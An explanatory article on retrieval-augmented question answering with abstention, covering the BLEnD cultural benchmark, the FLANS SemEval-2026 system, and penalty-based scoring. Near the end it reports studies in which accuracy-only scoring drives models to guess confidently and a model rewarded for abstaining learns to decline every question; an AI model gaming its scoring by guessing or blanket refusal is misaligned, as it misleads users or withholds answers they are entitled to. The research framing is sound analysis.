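# Retrieval-augmented generation with abstention: noisy knowledge bases, web search and answer quality in small language models

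## How a language model answers from retrieved text, and how it can decline

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds text relevant to a question and adds it to a language model's prompt. The model then generates an answer from both the question and the retrieved text. Developers use RAG for subjects about which the model learned too few facts in training, such as everyday life in most of the world's countries.

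A question-answering system can give a right answer, give a wrong answer, or abstain by outputting a fixed phrase such as NO_ANSWER or "I don't know". For example, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, asked five people from Azerbaijan "What street food do people from Azerbaijan like to eat?", and all five answered doner kebab. Asked the same question about their own countries, most of the American respondents named hot dogs and the Mexican respondents named tacos. If a system is asked the Azerbaijani question, "doner kebab" is right and "hot dogs" is wrong, although "hot dogs" would be right for the United States.

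A model can also try to answer the question from its training alone, without retrieved text. Researchers call this a closed-book answer, and it is the baseline for measuring any gain or loss from retrieval.

### The retrieval pipeline

The builder starts with a local knowledge base, a fixed collection of texts such as a few hundred Wikipedia articles. A program splits these texts into passages, often a paragraph or a few sentences long, because whole articles would soon fill the prompt and most of each article would be irrelevant to the question. Many builders let neighbouring passages overlap a little, so that a sentence cut off in one passage appears whole in another.

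Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedding model is a separate neural network, usually much smaller than the one that writes the answers, and is trained to give texts of similar meaning vectors that are close together. The program stores the vectors in an index. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026), a study of small models running on ordinary processors, points out that embedding takes far less computing power than generation because each passage needs to be embedded only once.

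When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector as well, and the program compares that vector with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p it is

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the "top k", where k is a small number that the builder sets.

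A toy example with two numbers per vector shows how retrieval can rank the wrong passage first. Suppose the street-food question has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A general article on Azerbaijani cuisine that never mentions doner has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a city guide that names the doner stalls has (1, 0), and an article on the country's railways has (0, 1). Their similarity scores are then 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. With k = 1 the prompt contains only the cuisine article, and k must be at least 2 to include the guide. The cuisine article is a distractor, a passage that looks relevant to the question but does not contain the answer. Similarity scores measure how close two texts are in subject, so a distractor can easily outrank the passage the model needs.

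The program then fills in a prompt template with instructions, the retrieved passages and the question. The model continues this prompt as it would any other text, generating its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does not have to use the passages. Its output depends on both the prompt and whatever facts the model retained from training, and it is often hard to tell from outside which of the two produced a given answer. *FLANS at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bogdanova, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline for questions about culture, with an instruction to return only a short factual answer.

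A live search engine can replace all the steps before the prompt. The program sends the question to the engine, which searches its own index and returns a ranked list of pages with a snippet of text from each. The program then pastes the snippets into the template, and the remaining steps are the same. Bogdanova and colleagues built a second version of their system around the search engine DuckDuckGo and considered its top eight results. With this method, known as web-search grounding, the builder doesn't have to collect texts but also can't choose them, and a snippet may break off just before the answer. Some systems therefore fetch the full pages, which makes the prompt much longer.

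To let the model abstain, the template needs one more line telling it to answer only if the passages support an answer and to output NO_ANSWER otherwise. Bogdanova and colleagues included such an instruction in their web version. Ordinary code then looks for NO_ANSWER in the output and records an abstention. But the model generates NO_ANSWER the same way it generates an answer such as "doner kebab", so the instruction makes the phrase more likely but does not guarantee that it appears when it should. A model may decline even when the answer is in its prompt, or answer confidently from a distractor.

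Alternatively, a separate component can decide whether to release or withhold the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a small additional model for this in *Sufficient Context*. They also describe a perfect system, which would answer correctly whenever the retrieved text and the model's own knowledge together contain enough information, and would otherwise abstain or ask for more.

### Why small models lack everyday facts

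Engineers measure a language model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025 most models below 10 billion parameters met that test. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, uses a range of 1 to 12 billion and includes some models of about 20 billion, so the boundary is a convention. The limit on size comes mostly from memory. A model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. It costs little to run, and with a local knowledge base the user's questions never leave the machine.

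Small language models usually know fewer facts than large ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates factual recall to the size of the model and how often the topic appears in its training text. It reviews an earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who estimated that language models can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 4-billion-parameter model can hold about one gigabyte of facts across every subject and language in its training.

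It is now less certain that a lack of room limits how many facts a small model can hold. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that the number of facts a transformer (the design behind most current language models) can memorise grows exponentially with its dimension, the width of the vectors it computes with. The paper attributes the linear relation between facts and parameters in earlier studies to too little tuning and training. A small model might then have space for the favourite street food of every country. But this finding concerns what training can achieve when the goal is to memorise facts. In general training on web text, a fact has to appear often enough for the model to learn it.

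The evidence on frequency strongly supports this. *Predictable Confabulations* cites Kandpal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention its subject, and Mallen and colleagues, who found a model's own memory reliable only for popular subjects. It also cites Yin and colleagues on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common facts suppress related but rarer ones. The wrong answers that Myung and colleagues examined from GPT-4, a large model, show a very similar pattern. GPT-4 often answered questions about North Korea from a South Korean perspective, and it drew on other countries of the Caucasus when asked about Azerbaijan.

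Language models have particular trouble with everyday habits because people rarely write them down. Myung and colleagues give the example of what is typically found in the backyard of a house. Anyone who lives in the country can answer, so hardly anyone has published the answer, except in a few heavily documented places such as North America. Encyclopedias cover festivals and national dishes far better than packed lunches. This lack of written material limits both what a model can learn in training and what a search can retrieve.

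Some questions have more than one answer. All five South Korean respondents named both Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival, and the lunar new year as holidays on which families reunite. In Britain, kebabs, burgers and fish and chips tied for favourite street food with two votes each. Retrieval can find a passage that supports one of these answers, but a passage about one town or generation may support an answer that few other people in the country would give.

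### The BLEnD questions

Myung and colleagues built BLEnD to measure this sort of knowledge. At least two native speakers from each country or region wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The researchers told them not to write yes-or-no questions and to avoid stereotypes and, where possible, purely factual questions. The researchers then removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They replaced "your country" with each place name and had native speakers translate the questions into the local languages.

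Five people from each place then answered each question. They had to have lived there for more than half their lives, except in the case of North Korea, where few candidates were available. They could give up to three short answers, or mark the question as unanswerable or foreign to their culture, and were not allowed to use search engines or AI services. Reviewers discarded nonsensical answers, merged variants of the same answer and counted the votes. On average, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five. Locals often disagree, so a system that reproduces one local's answer may miss the majority view.

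The original set covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 pairs of language and culture for a competition between question-answering systems, which Bogdanova and colleagues entered. Some of the new questions needed only a change of place, so a question about the most common snack for American schoolchildren became one about Australian schoolchildren. Another template is for questions about when people in a region typically have dinner, to be answered with a clock time.

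BLEnD comes in two forms, and they test rather different abilities. In the short-answer form the model has to produce the answer itself, in English or the local language. It scores a point if its output contains any answer that the annotators gave, even one with a single vote. "Tacos" therefore counts as right for the United States, where one person named them. (Deciding whether two differently worded answers match is a problem in its own right.)

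The multiple-choice form is only in English and has four options. The correct option is the local answer with the most votes. The wrong ones come mainly from other countries, so the Azerbaijani question might list doner kebab beside hot dogs, tacos and couscous. GPT-4 removed options too close in meaning to a local answer and invented others when other countries supplied too few. The researchers also dropped questions on which no two locals had agreed. This form is easier than the short-answer form, and a blind guess is right one time in four. Even a strong model does much better on it; Ousidhoum and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 43.4% on English short-answer questions about Morocco and 84.9% on multiple-choice questions about the country.

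A low short-answer score does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. When Myung and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about Ethiopia, it got 45.97% right in English but 25.85% when the same questions were in Amharic. Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but it cannot by itself make a model fluent in Amharic.

### Coverage, precision and two meanings of recall

BLEnD's standard scoring gives an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer. Measuring the effect of abstaining therefore requires separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 20.

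| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Attempted questions as a share of all questions | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Answer recall | Right answers as a share of all questions | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Precision | Right answers as a share of attempted questions | 60 / 80 = 75% |

Answer recall is coverage multiplied by precision (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60), so any two of the figures determine the third. One figure alone can be badly misleading. For example, a system that answers only one of 100 questions, and gets it right, has a precision of 100% but an answer recall of 1%. How to weigh the 20 errors against the 20 abstentions depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which none of the three figures measures.

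The word "recall" has a second use in this field. Retrieval recall is the share of questions for which the search step finds a passage containing the answer, whatever the model then does with it. If the search finds such a passage for 70 of the 100 questions, retrieval recall is 70%. The model might answer 52 of those 70 correctly and misread or ignore the passage for the other 18. It might also answer 8 of the remaining 30 correctly from its training alone. The total is 60 right answers, as before, but a better search engine would not help with the 18 questions the model got wrong with the answer in its prompt. Joren and colleagues observed both wrong answers from adequate text and right answers from inadequate text.

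Retrieved text lets a small model answer more questions correctly, but it also causes errors on some questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly or abstained from answering. Bogdanova and colleagues encountered this trade-off while developing their system, when searching the local knowledge base improved recall but worsened short answers to culturally subtle questions.

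## A small system from end to end: web search, a local knowledge base and a no-answer output

Bogdanova and colleagues competed in SemEval-2026 Task 7 as team FLANS. They built two versions of a system that answers questions in English, Spanish and Chinese. The base version uses a small local knowledge base. The web version adds live search, chooses between two larger models according to the language, and can abstain. Both use freely downloadable models run through Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer.

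### The base version

To choose a model, the team gave a subset of BLEnD's short-answer questions to four candidates: Phi-4-Mini, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion). Gemma 3 was the most accurate on Chinese questions, as well as faster and more consistent, but the team gives no figures for this comparison. The whole base version ran on a laptop with an Intel i5 processor, 16 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card.

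The knowledge base has about 700 entries from Wikipedia, each a sentence or short paragraph from an article's introduction. The team added about 200 facts by hand, such as countries' official currencies. For each question, the program searches these entries by vector similarity and prints the sentence it finds, or "NULL" if it finds nothing.

These entries are a poor match for the test. The Wikipedia articles cover national symbols, geography, history, culture and society, whereas BLEnD's questions are mostly about everyday habits. Knowing a country's currency doesn't help with a question about school snacks. The team doesn't report how often the search found a passage containing the answer, or how the base version scored without its knowledge base, so we can't tell from its scores whether the 900 entries helped.

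The team did measure the effect of the prompt. The organisers allowed participants to use BLEnD only for validation and testing, as ACL's *CFP SemEval-2026 Task 7* explains, so the team made its own reference answers for development. Native or near-native speakers wrote some, and GPT-4 drafted others for people to correct. The team then tried three prompts:

| Prompt | Short answers, average % right | Multiple choice, average % right |
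|---|---|---|
| Minimal: asks for one short, correct answer in the question's language | 16.15 | 76.46 |
| First refined: adds a role and a strict answer format | 33.57 | 83.57 |
| Second refined: adds a silent analysis before the answer | 44.40 | 73.81 |

The first refined prompt more than doubled the short-answer score with the same model and knowledge base. In Spanish, the score rose from 4.17% to 35.00%. A stricter format adds no facts, so the minimal prompt probably lost many points because Gemma 3 added extra words to a correct answer or switched language. The team adopted the first refined prompt as its default because it did reasonably well on both kinds of question.

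### One question through the web version

Bogdanova and colleagues give no worked example, but their description of the system implies that it would handle the street-food question, asked in Spanish about Mexico, in roughly the following steps.

The question comes with an identifier that contains the code "es-MX", for Spanish in Mexico. The program reads the language from the first half of the code and uses it to pick a model. Spanish and English questions go to Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Chinese questions go to DeepSeek LLM 67B, which has 67 billion, because the team found Mistral weak on those about particular regions.

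The second half of the code selects a database for the country. The team built one for each country from a few Wikipedia pages on topics such as its culture, cuisine, tourism and history. Choosing by code is quick and never picks the wrong country, but it works only because the organisers labelled every question. Someone who types a question in Spanish might live in Mexico, Spain or Ecuador, and BLEnD has different answers for each.

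Next, the program decides whether the model can answer without retrieved text. The team reserves this route mainly for encyclopedic questions and considers it unreliable for short answers about culture, so the street-food question should go on to a search.

The program puts text from DuckDuckGo's top eight results into the prompt and instructs Mistral to answer only if that text explicitly supports an answer. If a snippet describes the taco stands of Mexico City, Mistral should output "tacos", and the program stops. If the web search fails, the program looks for relevant text from Wikipedia and repeats the instruction. If that fails too, it outputs NO_ANSWER.

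Each stage relies on Mistral to recognise whether the text supports an answer, and the team describes no separate check. Suppose the best snippet is about street food in Texas and Mistral answers "hot dogs". The program can't distinguish this from a supported answer, so it stops before reaching Wikipedia. The team doesn't give the exact wording of the instruction, and none of the three prompts in the paper's appendix mentions NO_ANSWER.

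The order of the stages is also uncertain, because the paper contains four descriptions that do not agree:

| Part of the paper | Order of sources | If nothing works |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the design | Web search, then the country database (optional), then the model's own knowledge where applicable | NO_ANSWER |
| Comparison with ordinary RAG | Test for a direct answer, then web search, then a Wikipedia summary | NO_ANSWER |
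| Flow chart | The model alone, then web snippets and a Wikipedia summary if it is not confident | No abstention appears |
| Account of the final stage | Web search for customs, food and institutions; Wikipedia for encyclopedic or historical questions; the country database where available | Not stated |

The most important choice is when to use the model's own knowledge. If that comes first, the program can return a confident "hot dogs" before searching for anything. If it comes last, the model answers the questions that retrieval could not, and NO_ANSWER becomes rare, because a language model can nearly always name some street food. The flow chart has a box labelled "Confident answer?", but the team doesn't explain how the program measures confidence. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to look for the actual order in the team's published code.

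### Scores with and without the local database

Bogdanova and colleagues tested the web version twice with the first refined prompt. One run could use the country databases, and the other used only DuckDuckGo and Wikipedia. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Question set | With local database | Without local database |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, English | 16.67 | 16.67 |
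| Short answers, Spanish | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Short answers, Chinese | 33.33 | 66.67 |
| Short answers, average | 27.78 | 38.89 |
| Multiple choice, English | 83.33 | 83.33 |
| Multiple choice, Spanish | 61.11 | 72.22 |
| Multiple choice, Chinese | 91.67 | 83.33 |
| Multiple choice, average | 78.70 | 79.63 |

At face value, these figures suggest that a local knowledge base can make answers worse. With the database, the Chinese short-answer score was half as high and the Spanish multiple-choice score was 11 points lower. Only the Chinese multiple-choice score improved. The team suggests that the Spanish database introduced noise and plans to work on quality control.

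The differences may, however, come from very few questions. The team does not state how many it used, but 18 is the smallest total that gives both 61.11% (11 right) and 72.22% (13 right), so the Spanish drop may be a difference of two questions. The Chinese scores fit 12 questions in each format, with 4 right against 8 for short answers and 11 against 10 for multiple choice.

Larger totals such as 36 and 24 would also fit, but the base version's scores suggest the smaller ones. The team calculated those scores as simple averages over countries, but weighted the web version's scores by the number of questions. The base version's 41.43% on Chinese short answers is the average of 2 right out of 5 and 3 right out of 7. All its English and Chinese scores fit one group of five questions and another of seven, or 12 questions per language. All its Spanish scores fit groups of five, five and eight,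 or 18 questions. The whole development set therefore probably had about 42 questions.

With so few questions, chance could explain the differences. If the database had no real effect, each answer it changed would be equally likely to get better or worse. Two changed answers would then both change in the same direction half the time, and four would all do so one time in eight. If some changes cancelled out, the evidence would be weaker still. With 24 Chinese questions instead of 12, the same percentages would be much harder to attribute to chance.

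The database may have affected individual answers even when the scores are equal. If Mistral got 6 of 18 Spanish short answers right in both runs, the database might have had no effect, or it might have corrected two answers and made two others wrong. Only comparing the runs question by question would show which happened.

The number of right Chinese short answers halved, which is also puzzling. If the program consults the country database only after the web search has failed, the database can turn an abstention into an answer, but it cannot change a right answer from the web search. The program may have consulted the database earlier for some questions, or mixed its passages with the web results. Mixing is plausible because the team describes the final stage as a combination of several sources. The database may also have supplied a wrong answer before a Wikipedia summary could supply the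 right one, or the search results and the model's outputs may have differed between the two runs.

### Did local search improve recall?

Bogdanova and colleagues write that local search "improves recall but hurts the quality of answers" and describe the web version as favoring precision over recall. They report only accuracy, not how often the system abstained, so readers can't check either claim.

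Accuracy here is the same as answer recall, and the published scores contradict the claim. For short answers, answer recall was no higher with the database in any of the three languages, and was 11 points lower on average. The team may instead mean retrieval recall, since adding a source makes it more likely that a retrieved passage contains the answer, or coverage, since more text gives the model more opportunities to answer. Both are plausible, but the paper has no figures for either.

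The effect on precision is just as unclear. If there were 12 Chinese short-answer questions and the system with the database got 4 right, the other 8 could be errors, abstentions or a mixture:

| Possible outcome with the database | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 4 | 8 | 0 | 33.33% | 100% | 33.33% |
| Abstains whenever it would be wrong | 4 | 0 | 8 | 33.33% | 33.33% | 100% |

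A user would have good reason to trust the second system but not the first, even though their accuracy is identical. The run without the database got 8 right, and if the other 4 were errors, its precision was 67%. Adding the database could then have cut precision in half or raised it to 100%. The official results don't show which happened either, because the competition's exact-match scoring gives no credit for abstaining. The team may well have seen this trade-off while developing the system, but the paper asserts it without providing measurements.

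### Two versions with different models

The paper also compares the web version with the base version. On Chinese short answers, the web version scored 66.67% without the local database, and the base version's best score was 48.57%. The gain might come from the larger model alone rather than from web search, because the web version answered these questions with DeepSeek (67 billion parameters) and the base version with Gemma 3 (4 billion). The prompts also differed. The base version scored 48.57% with the second refined prompt and 41.43% with the prompt that the web version used.

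In English and Spanish, where the difference in model size is smaller, web search brought no gain. The short-answer score went from 24.29% in the base version to 16.67% with web search in English, and from 35.00% to 33.33% in Spanish. If the reconstructed totals are right, the web version got one fewer question right in English, while in Spanish both versions got 6 of 18 right and their scores differ only because the team averaged them differently. In Spanish multiple choice, the base version scored 85.00% and the web version without its database scored 72.22%.

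The comparison with and without the local database is fairer because both runs used the same models. But the large Chinese loss occurred with the 67-billion-parameter model, so it is not direct evidence about small models. Mistral was the only small model in the web version, and the database's only net effect on its results was the drop in Spanish multiple choice, which may amount to two questions.

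DeepSeek LLM 67B takes up about 33 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter, but the team ran its multiple-choice experiments on a MacBook Pro with 16 gigabytes of memory. The laptop would have had to read much of the model from disk repeatedly, or the team would have had to compress it far more heavily. The team does not report which it did or give any response times, so the Chinese route may be too slow to use on a similar laptop.

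The multiple-choice questions labelled "Chinese" are about China and Singapore, but they are written in English like all the others. The router sends them to DeepSeek only because of the code in their identifier. The scores of 91.67% and 83.33% on these questions therefore measure knowledge of the two countries, not the ability to answer in Chinese.

### A prompt that tells the model to guess

The second refined prompt instructs the model to work through four steps before it answers. The model should identify the language and the type of information wanted, decide which single fact is needed, recall relevant general knowledge, and avoid common mistakes such as giving several candidates. One of the rules at the end is "If uncertain, give your best plausible short answer based on general knowledge."

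In the base version, this prompt produced the highest short-answer scores in all three languages. A rule to guess should help when a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, since some guesses are right. But the team introduced the rule and the four steps together, so we can't tell which helped. The prompt also includes an instruction to prefer "the most standard, widely accepted answer". This is risky for questions about culture, because the answer the model is most likely to give may come from another country.

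In the web version, the same prompt scored 0% on short answers in English and Spanish and 8.33% (1 of 12) in Chinese. This is unlikely to be due to bad luck, since a system that could normally answer a third of the Spanish questions would get all 18 wrong less than once in a thousand attempts.

Bogdanova and colleagues do not explain the zeros. The instructions may have conflicted. The web version instructs the model to answer only when the retrieved text explicitly supports an answer, while the second refined prompt instructs it to fall back on general knowledge. Given both, Mistral may have output NO_ANSWER every time. It may instead have written out its analysis, which would not match the reference answers. There may also have been a fault in the code. The raw outputs would show which of these happened, and a count of abstentions alone would narrow it down.

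### Official results and stated limitations

The team submitted the base version, the web version and a mixture that used the base version for short answers and the web version for multiple choice. All three used the first refined prompt. Ousidhoum and colleagues, who organised the competition, list a single set of FLANS scores for each kind of question and do not identify the version behind it. They also tested GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction and no retrieval. These are some of the results on the newly written question sets, again in per cent:

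| Question set | FLANS | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, average of 31 sets | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| Short answers in English, Singapore | 61.0 | 85.2 |
| Short answers in Chinese, Singapore | 0.2 | 80.8 |
| Short answers in Spanish, Ecuador | 22.6 | 53.2 |
| Multiple choice, Australia | 71.54 | 90.25 |
| Multiple choice, Ecuador | 90.58 | 99.18 |

The team warns that FLANS's overall score is hard to interpret because the system covers only three languages and the others count as zero. However, this explains only part of the gap with GPT-4.1. FLANS scored points in several languages it was not built for, including 36.0% in French and 26.0% in Bulgarian. On the 15 sets of English short-answer questions, it averages 35.6%, compared with 59.4% for GPT-4.1.

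Chinese accounts for some of the rest. FLANS scored 0% on the Chinese short-answer questions for Taiwan and for mainland China, the second of which belong to the original BLEnD. It scored 43.4% when the questions about mainland China were in English, so the fault probably lay in how it produced or submitted answers in Chinese, rather than in what it could answer about China. Neither the team nor the organisers explain the zero scores, though Chinese had been the team's best language for short answers in development.

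In multiple choice, FLANS entered only three of the new sets and averaged 81.84%. This was much closer to GPT-4.1's score, as one would expect on an easier test.

These results compare a small local system with GPT-4.1, a far larger commercial hosted model, so they do not isolate the effect of retrieval. That would require scores for Gemma 3 or Mistral alone on the same questions. Retrieval did not guarantee a lead for large models either. The top-ranked team on short answers, king001, combined GPT-5.2 with retrieved passages about each region and averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without retrieval.

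Bogdanova and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems in a limitations section that appears in the published version of their paper but not in the March 2026 preprint. They list the narrow choice of languages, the unexplained zeros and the use of different models in the two versions. They plan to run both versions with the same models and compare them with strong baselines such as GPT-4. They also want to find out when web search helps or hurts, and to test the quality of retrieval, the design of the knowledge base, the routing and whether the answers are based on the retrieved text. To settle the question of recall and quality, they would also need to count abstentions separately from errors and use far more than 18 questions per language.

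## Deciding what a wrong answer costs

Under BLEnD's scoring, a system gains nothing by outputting NO_ANSWER instead of guessing. A builder who wants the system to abstain has to decide how much worse an error is than no answer. The usual method is to award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and to subtract a penalty λ for a wrong answer. With λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones.

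### When to answer

Suppose a model has a candidate answer, and the chance that it is right is p. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and costs λ points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0. Answering is the better choice when the expected score is above 0, which happens when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The table applies this rule to the street-food question about Azerbaijan, supposing that "doner kebab" has a 60% chance of being right.

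| Penalty λ | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score of "doner kebab" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |

The same rule applies with retrieval. If the search finds a passage that names doner kebab and p rises to 90%, answering becomes the better choice even at λ = 3.

Some graders give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 when λ is 3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that both schemes lead to the same decisions. They trace error penalties to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition.

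### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy is the case λ = 0. The threshold is then 0%, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even if "hot dogs" has only a 1% chance of being right for Azerbaijan, guessing it has an expected score of 0.01. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for any test that scores each response 0 or 1 and gives abstentions 0. They argue that such tests help explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently.

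Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors begin when a model trains on a large body of text in which some facts are too rare to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to output "I don't know" instead, but developers compare their models on benchmarks that give no credit for that answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave an abstention any credit, and it could still score one below a fair answer containing errors.

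Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini, but o4-mini was wrong more than three times as often. Any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini had also abstained on some questions it could have guessed correctly. When the prompt explained that only right answers earned credit, it abstained on 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

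Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that every test question should state its penalty for a wrong answer. They tried this on four large models, using a simple check that asks the model each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With no stated penalty, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer judged on accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of λ = 1, the check raised the model's score from 43 to 52. When the prompt stated the penalty, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at λ = 3 and λ = 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

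Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects on commercial grounds. In Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Xing expects users to abandon a chatbot that often admits ignorance, perhaps even at a rate of 30%, and warns that measuring uncertainty could take much more computing power. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts that leading benchmarks discourage abstention, but points out that companies take the serious consequences of errors in medicine or law into account when they decide how their products should behave, and that changing benchmarks only partly influences those decisions. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

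None of these objections is to the arithmetic, but it is harder to establish how much benchmark scores have shaped the models people use. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy, so developers must respond to other pressures too. The best evidence comes from training experiments such as *KARL* (2026), in which rewarding only right answers produced high accuracy but eliminated abstention.

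In some of the *KARL* experiments, a model rewarded for abstaining soon declined every question. This can happen because, under the scoring rule, a model that is usually wrong can raise a negative score to zero by never answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Training a small model with a high λ is therefore risky.

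### What retrieval gains and loses

Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails to produce a confident answer. Retrieval also changes which questions the model gets right, and whether that is an improvement depends on how good the model was without retrieval.

Suppose that a model attempts every question and that its closed-book accuracy is a. Retrieval corrects some of the errors and spoils some of the right answers. The gain rate g is the share of closed-book errors that it corrects, and the loss rate l is the share of closed-book right answers that it spoils. Of the original right answers, a(1 − l) survive. Of the original errors, (1 − a)g become right. The new accuracy is therefore

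a(1 − l) + (1 − a)g.

This is higher than a only when the gains, (1 − a)g, exceed the losses, al. Rearranging gives the condition

a < g / (g + l).

With g = 0.30 and l = 0.10, the break-even point is 0.30/0.40, or 75%:

| Closed-book accuracy | Right answers kept | Errors corrected | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

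The same search helps a weak model and harms a strong one, even though it corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The model with 90% accuracy gives so few wrong answers that the search spoils more answers than it corrects.

The rates g and l also change with the model and the topic. A model that readily follows any passage tends to have a high g and a high l. A knowledge base that works well for questions about festivals may be useless for questions about school lunches. A builder therefore has to measure both rates on the intended model and questions, which takes a large test set. With 100 questions and a closed-book accuracy of 90%, the estimate of g depends on only ten errors.

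The gain rate can be very high when the knowledge base contains the answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) collected one document for each of 1,000 factual questions, and 982 of the documents contained the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 28.6% of the questions right without the documents and 94.8% with them. With the documents, the model must have correctly answered more than 92% of the questions it had missed without them, counting abstentions as misses. Answers to questions about local culture are much harder to find by searching. When *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added web search for such questions, two models gained four to five points and another gained nothing.

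λ affects the break-even point only when the model can abstain, because otherwise every additional right answer means one fewer wrong answer. For example, a closed-book model might get 40 of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 40. With retrieval, it might get 55 right, get 35 wrong and decline 10. Retrieval then adds 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so it improves the score only if λ is below 1. At λ = 3, the score falls from −20 to −50, even though accuracy rises by 15 points.

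### Cultural questions scored with a penalty

MSQA is a useful test of the penalty because it counts abstentions separately from errors. Its 1,064 questions cover history, beliefs, social customs, language, and cultural products and symbols in 11 language groups: English, Chinese, French, Indonesian, Korean, Japanese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Spanish and Malay. Native speakers wrote the questions from sources in their own languages, such as encyclopedias, government sites, dictionaries and local forums. The researchers searched for direct English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43, so translating English pages would rarely supply the answer.

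Each MSQA question has one short answer that does not change over time. "What street food do people from Azerbaijan like to eat?" would not qualify, since tastes change and people name different foods. MSQA tests recorded facts about a culture, while BLEnD tests everyday habits. Having a single answer makes it easier to separate right from wrong, which matters more once errors are penalized.

The models answered each question five times in its original language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. (Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the 21 models tested, and it came first, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.) They report five measures:

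| MSQA measure | Meaning | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| CO | Right answers as a share of all questions | Answer recall |
| NA | Responses that commit to no answer, as a share of all questions | 100% minus coverage |
| IN | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | None |
| CGA | Right answers as a share of attempted questions | Precision |
| F | Harmonic mean of CO and CGA | None |

The closed-book results for three large models show how the choice of λ can change a ranking. The last two columns subtract λ times the percentage wrong from the percentage right:

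| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 11.9 | −74.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 14.0 | −54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 17.8 | −25.6 |

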